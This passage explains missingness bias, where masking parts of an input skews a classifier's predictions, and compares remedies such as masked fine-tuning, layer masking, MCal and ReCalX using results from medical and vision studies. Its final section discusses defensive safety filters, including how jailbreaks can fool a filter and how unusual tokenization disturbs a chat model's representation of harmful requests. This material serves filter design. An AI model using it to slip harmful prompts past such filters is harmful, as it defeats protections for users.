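These remedies all target missingness bias. For a model $f$, Sridhar and colleagues measure it as the KL divergence between the class frequencies on ablated and on clean inputs:

$$\text{bias}(f) = D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\text{Class}(f(x'))\big] \;\Big\|\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Class}(f(x))\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a clean input and $x'$ is an input with randomly chosen parts removed. $\text{Class}$ is a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class, so each average is a list of class frequencies.

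Suppose a brain-scan classifier predicts "tumour" for half of the clean scans. When black patches cover random regions of the same scans, it predicts "tumour" for only a fifth of them, although most of the tumours are still visible. The bias is then $0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx 0.19$. It would be zero if the frequencies matched.

Predictions can be wrong even when the bias is zero. If the patches changed as many predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumour", the frequencies would still match.

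A sensible classifier can also have a high bias. When the whole scan is masked, it can only use how common each class is. If 60% of scans are healthy, "healthy" is the best guess every time, and the bias is $\ln\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 0.51$. The measure is therefore most informative when enough of the input remains to determine the class.

### Crosswords, mazes and cartons

The term comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, which tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with small square patches blacked out. As more patches were removed, the model increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Once a quarter of a photograph was blacked out, most predictions were unrelated to its content.

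This also made the explanations unreliable. The researchers ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, and the regions it ranked highest agreed from one colour to another little more than randomly chosen regions would.

They then removed the regions ranked highest by four explanations: the ResNet's own, one from an identical network trained with another random seed, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. All four changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, so its reaction to black patches had hidden any difference in their quality. After the researchers trained a ResNet with half of the patches blacked out, its own explanation did better than the other three. Training a ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

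### Fine-tuning with random gaps

For text, Madsen and colleagues propose a similar remedy in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They fine-tune RoBERTa on batches in which half the examples are complete. In each of the others, they mask a randomly chosen share of the tokens, between 0% and 100%. Counterfactual Training also mixes complete and masked examples, but uses only a few fixed masking rates.

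Because the masks are random, their pattern can't leak the correct label as it did in many remove-and-retrain tests. The auditor also tests the same model that is deployed.

Madsen and colleagues tested two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets, with five random seeds each. On average, models with masked fine-tuning did as well on complete texts as models with ordinary fine-tuning. They improved most clearly on texts with every token masked. Only the length of such a text remains, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning reached that baseline, while those with ordinary fine-tuning fell below it.

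They also ran a statistical test comparing a model's internal activations on masked test examples and on validation examples. Only the models fine-tuned on masked examples passed consistently. But their validation examples were masked too, so a pass means that hiding the highest-ranked tokens affects the model much as hiding random ones does, not that masked text produces the same activations as ordinary text.

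With such a model, grading an explanation needs no retraining. These are the scores on short film reviews (SST-2), on the Recursive ROAR scale from 0 (random masking) to 100 (as damaging as masking everything at once):

| Attribution method | Masked fine-tuning | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 |
| Integrated gradients, signs ignored | 45.3 | 32.9 |
| Masking one token at a time, signs ignored | 54.9 | not tested |
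| Integrated gradients, signs kept | 105.6 | not tested |
| Masking one token at a time, signs kept | 171.3 | not tested |
| Search for the most damaging order | 187.3 | not tested |

Scores can exceed 100 because a method that keeps the signs can remove the evidence for the right answer and leave the evidence against it. The model then does worse than it would with no text.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that attribution methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful. But both masking methods use the same filler as the test, and one of them, a search, has an unfair advantage because it optimizes the score directly. The masking methods' lead also nearly disappeared on a set of artificial reading questions, where integrated gradients scored 136.3, masking one token at a time scored 136.0 and the search scored 139.2.

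The method needs roughly twice as many passes through the training data, and some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to converge on two sets of artificial questions. Developers also have to plan for it before they release a model. It relies on the mask token already used in training encoders, and Madsen and colleagues leave decoder-only models to future work. For those models, they suggest introducing a mask token in further training, or stating in a chat model's prompt that "[REDACTED]" marks hidden text.

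### Networks that skip the missing part

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, dropping the tokens for missing patches from a vision transformer's input nearly eliminated the skew towards unrelated classes. LIME's explanations also stopped depending on the fill colour, but because there was no longer anything to fill, this consistency doesn't show that the explanations are correct.

Convolutional networks such as ResNet slide small filters across the image, so they can't drop a patch. Balasubramanian and Feizi, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, work around this with "layer masking". At every layer, the method fills a thin strip along the edge of the gap with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so the filters never process a sharp black edge. It then applies the filters and passes an updated map of what is missing to the next layer.

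They removed more and more patches from ImageNet photographs and averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over the whole process:

| Filler | Random patches first | Most important patches first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

Covering random parts of the photograph with black or grey patches did more damage than covering the most important parts. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered squares look like a maze, while the important patches tend to lie together. With layer masking, removing the most important parts did more damage than removing random ones, as one would expect.

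Their work also shows a weakness of training on gaps. They covered an object exactly with a grey mask, so that sunglasses became a sunglasses-shaped grey area. Then they cut the mask into four pieces, swapped the pieces around, and compared accuracy on the two versions. The swapped pieces usually leave part of the object visible, so accuracy should be much higher with them. For sunglasses the difference was small, which suggests that the model could identify them from the intact outline. A ResNet trained on images with grey areas had learned to tolerate them, but for some classes it could still recognise the object from the shape of the mask.

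Built-in support for missing parts can even increase the bias. Sridhar and colleagues tested XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees and accepts tables with missing entries. Using this feature instead of filling in each column's average raised the bias from 0.102 to 0.213 on breast cancer data and from 0.106 to 0.285 on recordings of fetal heart rate. On hospital patient records, it lowered the bias from 0.117 to 0.081.

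A likely reason is that XGBoost sends a missing entry down a default branch at each split in a tree, and it chooses that branch during training. If the training table has no missing entries, XGBoost has no data on which to base the choice. It then accepts a missing entry without an error, but its response is as arbitrary as a language model's response to an unfamiliar mask token.

### Twenty numbers on top of a frozen model

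Sridhar and colleagues' own remedy, MCal, leaves the network alone and adjusts its raw scores, or logits. For a model with $m$ classes and logits $z$, the corrected logits are

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

$W$ is a grid of $m \times m$ numbers and $b$ a list of $m$, so a model with four classes needs only 20 numbers. To find them, the researchers run the model on pairs of clean and masked inputs and train the correction to turn the masked logits $z'$ into the model's own prediction on the clean input. If that prediction is class $c$, the loss for one pair is

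$$\log \sum_k e^{\,w_k \cdot z' + b_k} \;-\; \big(w_c \cdot z' + b_c\big)$$

where $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W$. The model is frozen, so $z'$ is fixed and only $W$ and $b$ can change. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex, or bowl-shaped, and subtracting a linear function keeps it convex. Training therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and each fit took at most five seconds. Convexity guarantees the best correction of this form for the training pairs, though a correction of this form may still not be good enough.

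The tests covered eight medical datasets: three of images with a vision transformer, two of exam questions with Llama 3.1 8B, and three tables with XGBoost. The fillers were black patches, the string "UNKWORDS" and column averages. These are the biases, averaged over different masking rates:

| Data | Original model | Retrained on masked inputs | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
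| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| Patient records | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer table | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart rate | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal beat retraining everywhere except on the brain scans. But it used a separate correction for each masking rate (16 for images and 10 for the other data), while a single retrained model handled every rate. With one correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than retraining. In longer training runs on the tabular data, retraining sometimes came out ahead, and sometimes even the single correction did.

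The fit also comes close to guaranteeing a low bias. At the minimum, the derivative of the average loss with respect to each $b_k$ is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{corrected probability of class } k\big] = \text{share of clean inputs predicted as class } k$$

On the training pairs, the corrected model therefore gives each class the right average probability, even if it gets individual inputs wrong. Some bias can remain because the bias measure counts top predictions instead of averaging probabilities. Accuracy is more informative, and Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal matched or improved the original model's accuracy at every masking rate.

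### Is the bias only superficial?

From these results, Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artifact of a model's outputs rather than a deep flaw in how the model represents its input. On this view, the network still detects the tumour behind the scattered patches, and only its final scores lean towards "healthy".

MCal can test this idea because its only input is the network's logits. Suppose two masked scans, one with a visible tumour and one without, produce the same logits. MCal then gives both scans the same answer for any choice of $W$ and $b$, so it can't recover a distinction that the network has lost.

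The gains in accuracy support the conclusion because the scores must have contained usable information. Comparing the corrected model's accuracy with that of a retrained model at the same masking rate would show how much of the problem is superficial. Any shortfall would be damage that the correction can't repair. The paper compares the two models on bias but not on accuracy. It also acknowledges that other kinds of model may be harder to correct.

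MCal's training target is also open to question. If black patches cover a tumour completely, the evidence is gone and the prediction ought to change, but MCal still trains towards the model's prediction on the unmasked image, "tumour".

This objection is weaker than it appears because the loss rewards accurate probabilities. If half of the scans with a certain masked output had the clean prediction "tumour", the best correction gives "tumour" a probability of 0.5. The correction works like a tiny version of the second network that Frye and colleagues trained to predict a model's full output from partial inputs.

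The correction can understate the tumour's importance because it learns from random masks, which often leave the tumour in view. Suppose the model gives some randomly masked scans a tumour probability of 0.40, and predicts "tumour" for 70% of them when they are unmasked. The correction then raises 0.40 to 0.70 for every masked scan with that output, including one whose mask covers exactly the tumour. If the model gave that scan a probability of 0.95 when unmasked, the credit for the tumour region falls from 0.55 to 0.25, even though the model relied on the region as much as before.

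The evidence that MCal improves explanations doesn't rule this out. With MCal, the model's confidence on the brain scans fell less when only the regions ranked highest by LIME or SHAP remained, which counts as better sufficiency. It also fell less when those regions were missing, which the paper counts as robustness. But if a correction were so strong that it always restored the clean prediction, confidence wouldn't fall in either test, and every region would get an attribution of zero.

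### Correct the confidence or the answer?

A more cautious correction comes from Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Their method, ReCalX, divides all the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature:

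$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher $T$ makes the model less confident. ReCalX fits a separate $T$ for each range of masking rates. It fits to the true labels, while MCal fits to the model's own predictions on unmasked inputs.

Decker and colleagues justify this with a formula for how much a set of visible features $S$ improves a model's predictions, compared with seeing nothing:

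$$v(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset\big) + I(f_S; Y) - \text{CE}(f_S)$$

$Y$ is the true class, and $P_Y$ is the share of each class in the data. $f_\emptyset$ is the output with everything masked, and $f_S$ is the output with only the features in $S$ visible. The first term is zero if a fully masked input produces the class shares, as it should. Otherwise, this term makes every set of features look more useful than it is. $I(f_S; Y)$ is the information the output contains about the true class, and $\text{CE}(f_S)$ is the calibration error, which makes $S$ look less useful.

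They also derive a bound on how far miscalibration can distort the explanation of a single prediction, but it is too loose to be useful. At 95% certainty, the bound on the mean squared error is at least $\sqrt{8 \ln 20} \approx 4.9$, even with perfect calibration. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error can't exceed 4.

Dividing by $T$ never changes which class has the highest score, so ReCalX would leave the masked brain scan labelled "healthy" and only adjust the confidence. Decker and colleagues want to keep the top class unchanged because a more flexible correction might distort the behaviour they are trying to explain. MCal can change the order of the classes, so it can undo the switch to "healthy", but this greater flexibility can also introduce behaviour the model never had.

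Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal reduces bias more than temperature scaling does. But their measure of bias counts only top predictions, which temperature scaling cannot change, so it could not have reduced the bias they measured. On the breast cancer table, temperature scaling left the bias unchanged at 0.102.

### Could a safety filter use this?

Sridhar and colleagues tested medical classifiers, so it is an inference that their method would work for safety filters. In theory, it suits a filter that scores prompts as "safe" or "harmful", because the method needs only six numbers for two classes, and a defender who masks copies of a prompt knows exactly how much of each copy is missing.

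The invented filter let the masked dog prompt through with a score of 0.40, below its threshold of 0.50. If masked harmful prompts typically score 0.40 and masked harmless ones 0.10, a correction or a lower threshold can still separate the two groups and would fix the mistake. If both groups score around 0.40, no correction can help. A defender can check which case applies by masking a few hundred labelled prompts and comparing the scores.

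The damage may be deeper in chat models. In OLMo-2-7B, splitting text into tokens in unusual ways disturbed the internal representation of harmful requests, which correcting the outputs can't undo. That experiment hid none of the text, so masking may have a different effect.

MCal trains its correction to match the model's prediction on the unmasked input. This suits an auditor who wants to explain that prediction, but it is a poor fit for defence. A defender masks prompts because a jailbreak may have fooled the filter on the original, and a correction trained on such prompts would learn to restore the wrong verdict. A defender would have to train it on human labels, as ReCalX does, or on plain harmful requests without any attack text.

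Masked fine-tuning also suggests a change to the filter in erase-and-check, whose shortened training examples were all safe. Developers could mask harmful and harmless prompts at the same rates, so that gaps no longer predict either label. But a fragment such as "my neighbour's dog" would then be labelled "harmful" whenever it came from a prompt about poison. The filter would learn how often such a fragment comes from a harmful prompt in the training data, which could lead it to block more harmless prompts.

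Neither MCal nor ReCalX can be applied directly to a chat model that refuses in free text. Both need the model's scores, which companies often don't release. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, MCal's $W$ would have ten billion parameters, more than many language models have. Sridhar and colleagues suggest keeping only the diagonal of $W$ when there are many classes, which leaves 200,000 parameters, including those in $b$. But that would correct the choice of one token at a time, and whether an answer is a refusal depends on many tokens together.
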